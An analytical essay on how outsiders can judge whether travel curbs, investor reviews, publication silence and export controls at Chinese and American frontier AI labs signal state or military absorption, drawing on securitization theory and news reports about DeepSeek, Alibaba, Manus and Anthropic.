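# Secrecy and staff travel restrictions at frontier AI labs as signs of state and military control

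## What it means for a state to treat an AI lab as a security matter

Frontier AI labs are companies and institutes that develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States. Since 2025 China has limited foreign travel by staff at DeepSeek and other AI companies, and in 2026 the United States began using classified tests to judge its most capable models. Outside observers therefore now see reports that a lab's researchers need permission to go abroad, or that a lab has stopped publishing its methods. The lab may not explain the change and the government may not confirm it, so observers have to work out the reason themselves. The state may have quietly turned the lab's work over to its armed forces or intelligence agencies, but there are also many ordinary explanations.

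### Securitization, in speech and in action

Political scientists call it securitization when a government moves something out of ordinary politics and into the realm of national security. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver set out the idea in a 1995 book chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He treated "security" as a speech act, meaning an utterance that does something by being spoken, as a promise does. A state representative who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver distrusted this move because power holders can always use the label to gain control over an issue. On his account, a matter becomes a security problem when elites declare it one.

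*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) offered a method for distinguishing securitization from mere politicization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a securitizing actor, usually a government or someone else with authority, presents something valuable as facing an existential threat. If an audience accepts the claim, emergency measures that normal rules would not permit become legitimate. Without that acceptance, the claim is only a "securitizing move". A political issue, by contrast, is handled through budgets, laws and public argument under the usual procedures. Traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, but governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and suspended rights.

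Buzan and his co-authors applied this definition to the economy, the environment, society and domestic politics as well as to military affairs, so a state can securitize a lab purely as an economic asset. For example, China's new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026, permit exit bans on people whom the authorities deem a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The word "security" in such a rule does not by itself imply a military purpose.

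The emphasis on speech is awkward for AI labs, because the controls often come to light without anyone announcing them. The people who described the Chinese travel limits to Bloomberg asked for anonymity. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, traces how later scholars shifted their attention from declarations towards practices and instruments such as databases, regulations and administrative routines. One of its examples is Basaran's research on airport waiting zones, which look exceptional but which states often create through ordinary laws. If that is right, the lack of a declared emergency does not rule out securitization.

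Securitization here means the process by which a state comes to treat a matter as one of national security and so to justify exceptional controls over it, whether an official announces this or only the controls are visible. When only the controls are visible, observers have to infer the reason for them and can be mistaken, since a government may hold someone's passport for reasons unrelated to technology.

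Balzacq and his co-authors note that researchers have applied the theory overwhelmingly to democracies, but it may also fit China, because the audience need not be the public. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked the British public's moral support for invading Iraq but got Parliament's formal agreement, which was what he needed. For AI labs, the audience that matters may be a small circle of officials, in Washington as much as in Beijing.

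### Protection, control, use and absorption

When a lab is called "securitized", the state could be doing any of four things with it, and news coverage tends not to distinguish between them.

The mildest form of security treatment is protection, in which the state tries to keep a lab's knowledge and people from leaving, whether through theft or recruitment by foreign employers. A rule that researchers need permission before flying abroad is a typical sign. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) described the Chinese limits as an apparent escalation of efforts to safeguard the country's technology and catch up with the United States. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, likewise interpreted them as a way to guard trade secrets in a commercial race.

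Control extends further, to decisions that a company's owners and managers normally make, such as who may buy the company, where it may sell, and what it may release. In April 2026 Chinese officials demanded that Meta unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. They also barred the co-founders from leaving the country, as Nusca recounts. Travel limits are therefore a poor guide to a government's motives, because it can impose them to protect secrets or to control a business deal.

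A state uses a lab when its armed forces or intelligence agencies are customers for the lab's products, as they are for other firms' trucks and spreadsheets. The clearest sign is a model running on military systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* pointed out that in early 2026 the Pentagon was fighting a war in Iran with Anthropic's model operating across its classified systems, while calling the same company a threat to national security.

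Absorption, the condition that worries people most, occurs when military or intelligence bodies direct a lab's main models, staff or computing power, or when these chiefly serve such bodies. A concrete sign would be an order reserving most of a lab's chips for a defence ministry, or the transfer of its leading engineers to a secure site. A lab that earns a twentieth of its revenue from the army is a supplier and has not been absorbed. Absorption does not depend on ownership, since a state-owned lab may work mainly on hospital software while a private lab does little except intelligence work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government could centralise development without nationalising any company, through a state project that took up the computing resources anyone else would need to train a frontier model.

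A state can meet one of these four conditions for years and never go on to a more severe one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* comes close to treating them as successive stages in its forecast for the United States. It expects the government to gain visibility into the labs first, then give conditional permission for some training runs and releases, then integrate the labs' operations with defence and intelligence work, and seize the labs outright only as a last resort after a crisis. This sequence may be a good forecast, but it is a poor guide to interpreting a single event.

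States ordinarily protect a valuable industry without controlling it, guarding its secrets while managers run the companies. A state can also control a company without using its products, since a government can object to a foreign buyer even when its own army has no interest in the product. The Manus order shows that Beijing did not want Meta to own the company, but it is not evidence that the Chinese military has used Manus's products.

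A state can use a lab's models without controlling the lab, and open-weight models make this common. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that training produces, so an army can use the model without a contract or permission from the lab. The bibliography of *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a report titled "PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications". Llama is Meta's open-weight model, and its use by the Chinese military would not show that the military runs Meta. The same caution should apply when the model comes from DeepSeek. Even a government that pays for a model often deals with cleared contractors instead of the lab. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that these contractors sit between the government's requirements and the models they build into its systems.

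The difference between using a lab and absorbing it showed most clearly in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified environments but barred their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to let a supplier veto how it used the models. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* reports that the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Agencies had six months to find other suppliers, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Government’s Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement*. A government that already directed a lab would have had no reason to threaten it, so the dispute is decent evidence that, at that moment,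 the American military used Anthropic's models heavily but had not absorbed the company, and that some officials wanted more say than they had.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing's broad powers give it less need to seize an AI lab, because it can already steer one through filing requirements, data rules, procurement and informal guidance. A takeover could also drive away engineers and slow the work that made the lab valuable. This argument is about incentives, so it cannot rule out a secret programme at a particular company. But it does mean that strong state influence over a Chinese lab should be expected whether or not the military is involved.

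### Markers and what they are worth

Outsiders cannot inspect how a lab divides its chips or what its engineers do all day. They argue from markers instead. A marker is an event or pattern visible from outside, such as a travel limit, that people take as evidence of something hidden. Four come up again and again:

- travel limits on staff, of which the reports about DeepSeek employees' passports are the best known;
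- state reviews, in which a government examines a lab's investors, sales or exports before it lets them go ahead;
- publication silence, a measurable fall in what a lab discloses compared with its own past;
- classification, where a government puts information about models under secrecy law, as the United States has done with the threshold in Executive Order 14409.

The strength of any of these signs as evidence of state control depends on how often it appears at labs under state control and how often it appears at other labs. News reports seldom mention either figure. Suppose a colleague comes to work in a suit and the person at the next desk suspects a job interview. The suit is no evidence of that at a law firm where everybody wears one. It makes an interview a fair guess at a software company where everybody else wears T-shirts, although the colleague could also be going to a funeral.

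The first quantity is the base rate, which is how common a marker is among all comparable organisations, whether or not they do military work. In the office example, it is how common suits are among all the staff, whether or not they have an interview. (Statisticians often use the term for how common the hidden condition is, here the share of labs that are absorbed. That share matters too, because if hardly anyone in the office is looking for a job, even a surprising suit probably has another explanation, such as a funeral.) The second quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the marker if the lab is absorbed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the lab is not. In the law firm, a suit is almost certain either way, so the ratio is about one and seeing a suit should not change the observer's belief. In the software company the ratio is large, so a suit should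 make the observer think an interview is more likely than before.

To judge whether travel restrictions show that a lab has been absorbed, one needs to know how many labs with no military role also impose them. The usual mistake is to consider only that an absorbed lab would restrict its researchers' travel, which is probably true but nearly useless on its own. Nusca notes that Chinese authorities have for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned enterprises, a great many of whom must have no connection to weapons. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a report for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, likewise says that such controls are more familiar among state-firm executives, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading scholars, and that the AI limits extend them to private technology firms.

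How unusual DeepSeek's travel approval rule looks depends largely on the comparison. It looks routine next to the rules at China's state-owned enterprises, but striking next to the practices of private Chinese software companies a few years ago. The second comparison is perhaps more natural for a private start-up, but it still does not justify inferring military work. Labs that are "not absorbed" include those that the state protects, those whose sales it controls and those whose products its army buys, and all of them can show the same markers. A travel rule may be rare among software companies in general and still be common among companies that a government merely wants to shield from poachers. A marker points towards absorption in particular only if it is rare among those companies as well.

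### Why outsiders watch at all

Satellites can photograph a new missile's test ranges and silos, but a data centre looks the same from above whether its frontier model serves shoppers or a cyber command. The Cairo Review notes that reports in early June 2026 suggested the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to help find vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If a state put a whole lab to work of that kind, the military balance could shift before anyone saw a weapon. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* counts disturbances to the balance of power that trigger military escalation among the risks of advanced AI. Missing such a case could therefore be very dangerous. A false alarm could be too, because of what the political scientist John Herz described in 1950 as the security dilemma: one state takes a precaution, others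 cannot tell whether it is defensive and take precautions of their own, and everyone ends up less safe. If Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to read every tie between an American lab and the American government as evidence of containment. It also says that certain shocks could push Washington to tighten control of its own labs, including evidence that a rival has paired frontier models with military or intelligence systems. An American official who mistakes a Chinese passport rule for that evidence could help to push American labs closer to the Pentagon, which would give analysts in Beijing real military ties to report.

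## Finding out who restricted the travel of Chinese AI staff, and why

Most coverage of travel limits on Chinese AI staff is based on four news reports published between February 2025 and September 2026. All four rely on unnamed sources. Other outlets rewrote these reports, sometimes working from one another's versions, so ten articles about DeepSeek employees' passports may well all come from a single report. It helps to find the original and check whom the reporters identified as imposing the limit, because retellings often get that detail wrong.

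### The four original reports

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were instructing leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. It cited people familiar with the matter, according to Taipei Times (2025). There was no formal ban. GZERO Media (2025) described warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where DeepSeek's parent company has its headquarters. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials also warned executives in other strategically sensitive industries, and the warnings covered visits to American allies unless they were absolutely necessary. None of these accounts gives the number of people warned or any penalty for travelling anyway. The White House and China's State Council Information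 Office did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

In March 2025 Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported only on DeepSeek, in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said that company executives had recently forbidden some employees who develop its AI models from travelling abroad freely. Two other people said that the provincial government of Zhejiang had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek had about 130 staff and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, about 200, but that nobody had established how many of them the limits affected or whether the managers were acting on government orders.

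The next big report came fourteen months later and did name the state. On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Bloomberg attributed this to an unstated number of people familiar with the matter. The government had notified startup founders, researchers and executives, chosen for their importance to the country rather than just their seniority or employer. Bloomberg could not say how far down the hierarchy the rule reached or which jobs officials might add. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to its questions. Bloomberg also reported that some private-sector AI engineers already had to tell the authorities about their foreign trips, though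 not necessarily wait for permission, so the change for them in 2026 was that the authorities could now refuse.

Bloomberg reported on the restrictions again on 28 September 2026. According to 黃's account of that report, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now needed government approval even for short trips, because officials regarded the executives' work as vital to national security. The measure was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone on the list. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule and that the government planned to add more names to the list over time.

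These four reports describe different measures, so they do not all confirm the same fact. Both of the 2026 reports come from Bloomberg and may share some sources. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, repeated Bloomberg's May story for Reuters within hours, but this adds no confirmation, because the article noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

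One small piece of independent reporting appears in *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (星島日報, Sing Tao Daily, 2026). An executive at a well-known mainland AI-chip company told the newspaper that he and certain colleagues had faced limits on leaving the mainland for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He said his wife and children could still travel, and the children could apply to study abroad as usual. He is a single anonymous source, but his account fits Bloomberg's caution that the family rule may not cover everybody.

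### How retellings change the story

Accounts of who held DeepSeek employees' passports changed quickly as news outlets repeated the story. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, cited The Information as reporting that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key research and development staff. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* also named High-Flyer as the holder but said it had been "compelled", and the headline strongly implied that the authorities had compelled it. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opened by saying that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, but said two paragraphs later that High-Flyer had done so. The Information's three sources had not described a confiscation by the state.

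One likely reason for the confusion is that The Information reported the travel limits and the investor screening side by side. According to two people, the provincial government was doing the screening, and a shortened account could easily attribute the travel limits to it as well. NDTV's article could also lead readers to count the same sources twice. Besides The Information, it mentioned a journalist at The Verge who had cited three unnamed people on the purpose of the travel bans. The Information also had three sources, very probably the same people, but a hurried reader could count six.

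Dates and scope also change as the story is retold. In May 2026 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* wrote that the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year", in March, shortly after the company released its R1 model. R1 came out in January 2025, so that March was fourteen months before the article. The wrong year makes a slow and patchy development look like a crackdown that spread across an industry in about ten weeks. The Next Web also wrote that top engineers at private firms were being asked to hand their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's text mentions held passports only in connection with state-owned enterprises and Communist Party officials, and describes an approval requirement for the AI staff. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* widened the rule from selected individuals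 to "people working in AI at private firms".

The retellings may still be right in substance, and High-Flyer may well have acted after officials spoke to it privately. But this is a guess that goes beyond the reporting, so it should not be used as evidence of state control.

### Which rule applies, and what it would imply

There are several ways to stop a Chinese engineer from traveling, and they suggest very different things about the engineer's work.

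| Route | Who decides | Whom it reaches | Reported use in the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The employer | Its own staff | DeepSeek, March 2025 (The Information) |
| Informal advice | Officials, without a formal order | Anyone they choose to warn | AI founders and researchers, February 2025 |
| Approval list | "Relevant authorities" | People judged important to the country, and some relatives | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, 2026 (Bloomberg); legal basis not stated |
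| Secret-related status | The employer and the state, according to the post | People whose posts give access to state secrets | One AI-chip company (星島日報) |
| Exit ban | Courts, police or other state bodies | A named person | Two co-founders of Manus, 2026 |
| State Council regulation | The competent authorities | People who break technology-export rules, among others | None in these reports |

Company policy is the weakest evidence of state involvement. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek, for example, had its own reasons to keep engineers away from foreign recruiters once DeepSeek became world-famous. The Next Web reasonably warns that firms and officials sometimes present the same arrangement as corporate policy and sometimes as government guidance, which blurs the distinction in practice. Still, there are ways to tell the two apart. An employer should no longer be able to keep an employee's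 passport after the employee resigns, whereas a government list can still restrict that person in the next job. An employer also has no obvious authority over an engineer's spouse, so the September 2026 report, if it is accurate, is much better evidence of state action than the March 2025 report about DeepSeek.

Informal advice shows little more than that officials are worried. It leaves no document to check, and a founder can in principle ignore it, although few people running a company in Zhejiang would want to defy the provincial government.

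A travel restriction would be most informative if it came from secret-related status. Under China's State Secrets Law, people whose jobs give them access to state secrets are secret-related personnel and need approval to go abroad. After they leave such a job, the law still limits their travel and their choice of new employer during a cooling-off period. An official can put an engineer on an approval list simply because she is brilliant, but she should become secret-related only if her job gives her access to something the state has classified. So if DeepSeek's model developers held this status, it would be real evidence that classified material had entered the lab.

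Finding that a lab has secret-related staff would not show that it does military work. Chinese law lets the state classify economic and scientific matters as well as defence ones, and a lab that had customised a model for one ministry might need a few secret-related staff for that contract alone. An observer would want to know how many people held the status and whether they included the team training the main models.

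Apart from one Sing Tao headline, no report describes staff at Chinese frontier labs as secret-related personnel (涉密人員), the legal status that would best indicate classified work. The Sing Tao article supports the term only for the chip company, whose executive counted himself among its secret-related personnel. Its headline applied the term to the AI specialists in Bloomberg's story, but its own summary of that story does not support this. Bloomberg wrote of people "considered strategically important", which is a judgment about their value rather than their access to secrets. For DeepSeek, the closest evidence is a phrase ForkLog quotes from The Information, which said the travel ban was meant to protect information that "may constitute commercial or even state secrets". That wording is tentative, and ordinary trade secrets would satisfy it.

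Under China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, the authorities can stop a named person from leaving the country because of a criminal case, an unresolved civil suit or national security. An exit ban on an AI founder might therefore concern fraud, a debt or a disputed sale. In the Manus case, the authorities barred two co-founders from leaving while investigating the sale to Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg.

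The newest legal tool for restricting travel is the State Council's regulation on exit and entry, published in July 2026 and in force from 15 September. According to 黃, the authorities may stop citizens from leaving if they have violated rules on export control or on the import and export of technology and their conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express adds that people who engage in illegal activities abroad can face a ban of six months to three years, counted from their return to China. Both provisions depend on what a person has done, but some coverage omits that condition. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, wrote that the rules let the authorities hold back engineers and founders "if their expertise threatens" industrial and technological security. If that were the test, the rules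 would affect almost everyone at a frontier lab, rather than only the engineers who break export law.

The regulation cannot explain the limits at DeepSeek and Alibaba, which came before it took effect. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, treats it as the legal basis for the later family rule. The timing fits, because Bloomberg reported that rule two weeks after the regulation took effect. But the published grounds fit badly, since a child who wants to go on a school trip has not violated export controls. Either officials are reading the regulation very broadly, or the family rule rests on some other authority, perhaps an unpublished one.

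Officials may have that much discretion. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that terms such as security "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only once there are cases. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, saw the regulation partly as a message that China will act against leaks. If Loh is right, the regulation may mainly affect people who are never banned from travelling, by discouraging them from applying for a visa.

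The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites a separate set of rules that apply to companies. These outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict sending technical staff across borders. If a Chinese lab stops posting engineers to its Singapore office, the rules are a plausible, mundane explanation that doesn't involve passport restrictions.

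### How common passport controls are in China

China has long controlled the passports of academics, public employees and state-company executives, according to Nusca. Bloomberg's May 2026 report adds Communist Party officials and nuclear scientists to that list. 吳 reports that the limits for some sensitive posts already covered family members before 2026, so even the family rule has precedents outside the private sector.

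Nuclear scientists are the only group on these lists with an obvious connection to weapons. A state-owned company may keep a manager's passport because his superiors worry about corruption, and a local official may have to hand his in because party rules treat everyone of a certain rank alike.

Neither Bloomberg nor Nusca gives numbers for any of the groups, so the base rate of travel restrictions can only be estimated roughly. It is evidently high among senior state employees. At private technology firms it was probably low until recently, since Bloomberg called the extension to private firms unusual. But it was not zero, because the chip executive's restrictions go back several years and some AI engineers at private firms had to report their trips before they needed approval for them.

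Travel limits have also become more common at private AI firms, so how to interpret one depends on when it was imposed. In March 2025, DeepSeek was the only private lab known to have such a limit, and it was fair to ask what was special about the company. By October 2026, the government's growing list included people at Alibaba, a company best known for online shopping, as well as chip executives and start-up founders. A limit on another lab's researchers is now mostly evidence of their skill.

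The way officials choose people also weakens travel limits as evidence that a lab has been absorbed. If they pick individuals for their importance to the country, the list will include the best engineers at every leading lab, even those that have never had a military customer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 per cent of absorbed labs have staff on such a list and 80 per cent of other leading Chinese labs do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so learning that a lab has people on the list should barely change anyone's opinion about whether it has been absorbed. Travel limits would be strong evidence only if most unabsorbed frontier labs let their top people travel freely, and since May 2026 there has been little reason to think that they do.

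### Why Beijing might want its engineers at home

The reports give several possible motives, all of which could apply even if a lab does not work for the army. More than one could apply at once, but they would lead to somewhat different rules, so the terms of a restriction give some clue to the reason for it.

Fear of leaks is the explanation with the most direct support. The Wall Street Journal's sources and The Information, as quoted by ForkLog, both give as a reason that engineers abroad might reveal what their companies know. Engineers know far more than their companies publish, including which experiments failed and what the next model will look like. This is true even at DeepSeek, which gives its models away and whose open-source image The Decoder contrasted with the restrictions. A government worried about leaks would restrict travel to every foreign destination for the people with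 the most valuable knowledge, as the approval list of May 2026 appears to do.

Fear of detention abroad fits the earlier advice better. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials thought the United States might hold AI executives as bargaining chips, and compared this to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Trump's first term. A government with that fear would warn people away from the United States and countries likely to cooperate with it, which is what officials reportedly did in early 2025. It would not need to control trips to Hong Kong, where the chip executive also needs permission to go. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. He may have declined out of the same caution, or because he was busy a few weeks after the release of R1.

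Preventing poaching is the most natural motive for an employer. NDTV mentioned a wish to stop key employees from leaving DeepSeek, and holding passports for this reason would be like imposing a strict non-compete clause, but harsher. There is little evidence that China is losing many people this way. The Next Web cites an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, but does not say how much of that talent was Chinese. If Chinese engineers followed the general trend, foreign recruitment was a smaller threat in 2026 than a decade earlier. Even so, losing a few key people could hurt a lab of 130.

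Founders can leave and take the company with them, as those of Manus did when they moved its headquarters to Singapore. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University quoted by Prior, sees the new exit controls as part of a response to economic weakness and capital outflows. He says the authorities are determined to stop "entrepreneurs and skilled personnel from leaving the country". Prior also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in the previous year, the most since records began in 2006. On Gao's account, AI founders concern the authorities for much the same reasons as other rich people who can move abroad.

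It also explains the family rule. An executive's teenage son is unlikely to know how to train a frontier model, but an executive whose family is at home has a strong reason to come back. 吳 reports that the official aim is to keep core staff and their close relatives from leaking information, and mentions outside speculation that the real aim is to stop whole families from fleeing. This is only speculation, but it explains the inclusion of children better than the official reason does. The collapse of the Manus sale is an obvious possible trigger, but Bloomberg's sources said in May that the restrictions were not necessarily linked to it, and 黃 notes that in September there was still no evidence of a direct link.

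The leak and flight explanations already account for everything in the four reports. A government that had absorbed a lab would probably restrict travel too, and its rule could look exactly like the approval list. But absorption would help explain the reports only if they described something the other two explanations didn't cover, such as restrictions on everyone at one lab, including junior staff with no special knowledge, while similar people at rival labs travelled freely. Bloomberg describes nearly the opposite, a list of individuals selected from different companies.

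Several observers think the limits will backfire. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent, as Nusca reports. Heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggests that a policy meant to keep specialists in the country could do the reverse. The rule binds people once they are important, so an ambitious 25-year-old who may want to work abroad some day has a reason to go now, before anyone puts her on a list. Bloomberg predicts that people will make this kind of choice early and expects Chinese AI firms to find recruitment harder. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, chief economist for Asia-Pacific at the bank Natixis, argues in Prior's article that restricting skilled workers will do more damage than tightening capital flows, partly because some engineers will refuse overseas jobs if they fear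 an indefinite ban.

These are forecasts, and none of them comes with figures on engineers who have left or turned down a job. The limits may well work in the short run, since someone whose passport has been locked away cannot move to California. If the critics are right, the damage will appear slowly, as students stay abroad after their degrees and founders incorporate in Singapore from the start. Beijing may know this and accept the damage. Its willingness to do so suggests that it values these people highly, but the reason could be commercial competition with the United States rather than anything they might do for its armed forces.

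## Reading Chinese state reviews of AI investors, sales and model exports

Reports of travel limits rarely identify the official who ordered them. Reviews of a lab's investors, sales and exports are often easier to trace, because a government that stops a sale usually has to tell the buyer which office is stopping it. An observer can ask which body runs a review, what law gives it that power, what it can block, and whether a military or intelligence agency takes part.

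If a trade ministry stops a lab from selling a model abroad under a law that also covers solar panels, the most likely reason is industrial policy. The same order would be good evidence of military use if a defence ministry issued it because the navy relied on the model. The ministry's legal powers also matter, because an office that can only turn away a foreign buyer has no authority to reassign the lab's chips or engineers.

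A military seat on the reviewing committee is weaker evidence of military control over a company than it may seem. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The Treasury chairs it, the Defense Department is a member, and the intelligence agencies supply threat assessments. In 2019 the committee pressed a Chinese company to sell the dating app Grindr, apparently because of worries about users' personal data. The Defense Department's seat on the committee did not mean that it controlled Grindr.

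### Who may invest in a lab or buy it

The 2025 screening of DeepSeek's potential investors is the hardest of the Chinese reviews to assess, because no account identifies the Zhejiang government department responsible or any law authorising it. Officials reportedly decided who could meet the company's managers, which is a weaker power than blocking an investment. In The Decoder's view, the aim was to prevent data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions.

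A province has ordinary reasons to screen DeepSeek's investors. The company's founder was receiving invitations to meet the national leadership, and local governments were building its models into their own systems. A provincial official who let a foreign fund quietly buy a stake would have had to explain why. If the military had already taken over DeepSeek's work, the central authorities would probably guard the company themselves. The province's role is only weak evidence against a takeover, though, because Beijing could have asked it to do the screening.

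The Manus case is much better documented. On 27 April 2026 the office that runs China's foreign investment security reviews banned Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it, according to 凤凰网's *Manus：将恢复以独立公司的形式运营* (2026). The office is part of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, and acted under review measures in force since 2021. Those measures cover investment in arms and other defence work, but also foreign control of important technology in general. The reviewers found a security risk that no conditions on the deal could remove.

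虎嗅网's *Manus 16个月* (2026) gives three concerns behind the ban: that Manus should have declared the sale because it had done its core research in China, that its core technology might fall under export controls, and that its training data might have left the country unlawfully. 杨's *消息称 Meta 已完成与 Manus 运营分离* (2026) reports that state television said the ban was aimed at "bathing-style" expansion abroad, a phrase that suggests a company washing off its Chinese origins by moving its headquarters. None of these concerns depends on a military customer.

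Later events suggest that the state did not want Manus for military work. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data in June. In July the Chinese internet company Tencent was negotiating to lead a group of Chinese investors that would buy Manus back for about $2 billion, the price Meta had paid, without Tencent taking control. In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again, and it still planned to sell its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to customers around the world. The state could easily have used the separation from Meta to steer Manus to a defence contractor or a state-owned company, but there is no report that it tried.

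The exit bans are harder to interpret, because neither Nusca nor Bloomberg names the body that imposed them. The most natural explanation is that they gave Chinese reviewers leverage over the sale. The reviewers had little direct power over Meta in California, but they could stop the people it had acquired in the deal from leaving China. Meta had planned to make Manus's founder, Xiao Hong, a vice-president, according to 虎嗅网.

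### What a lab may send abroad

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The limits would cover open-weight and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI companies and toughening penalties for technology theft under national security law, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

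One stated worry was that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how much AI could speed up cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a later Reuters report. This worry had also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. Any cyber command would be interested in a Chinese equivalent of Mythos, so a lab that builds one deserves closer attention than a lab that only restricts travel.

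The Commerce Ministry led the discussions, according to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). That entry is an AI-generated summary in an incident database and would be weak evidence on its own, but the same ministry took the next public step. On 16 October, it and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports. The Commerce Ministry's notice (商务部, 2026), which is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, invited public comments until 15 November.

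The catalogue has two lists. Companies cannot export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence to export those on the restricted list (Shanghai government, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025). The draft would prohibit exports of AI agents designed for national defence, technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The restricted list could include models with 2 trillion parameters or more, according to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing lab Moonshot, are both above that size.

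The draft is milder for most foreign users than the July ideas. It exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so these users could still reach Chinese models. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases and said the ministry had consulted major companies beforehand. The notice does not mention a lab's funders or leaks by its staff, but it requires a company to register with the ministry if a foreign party gains control of listed technology, a rule that closely fits the Manus sale.

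The registration duty took effect at once and lasts until a final catalogue comes into force. Before licensing a listed technology for use abroad, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, completed the procedure within about a week. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some forthcoming models as well as recent ones. The same state-linked account assured companies that they could carry on with "commercialization efforts as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

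The source of this account has an obvious interest in calming foreign customers, but the quick clearance is some evidence against absorption. If the state had reserved DeepSeek's main models for its armed forces, it would probably not let foreigners download them after a week-long review. The clearance does not rule out that DeepSeek builds a separate model for the military and never tries to export it.

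A technology's presence in the catalogue is poor evidence of military work, because many of the entries are civilian. Until July 2025 the prohibited list included traditional Chinese architectural techniques. The revision that removed them also added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the list as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, took the battery entries as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in the field. The October draft lists gene therapy and solar cells alongside AI.

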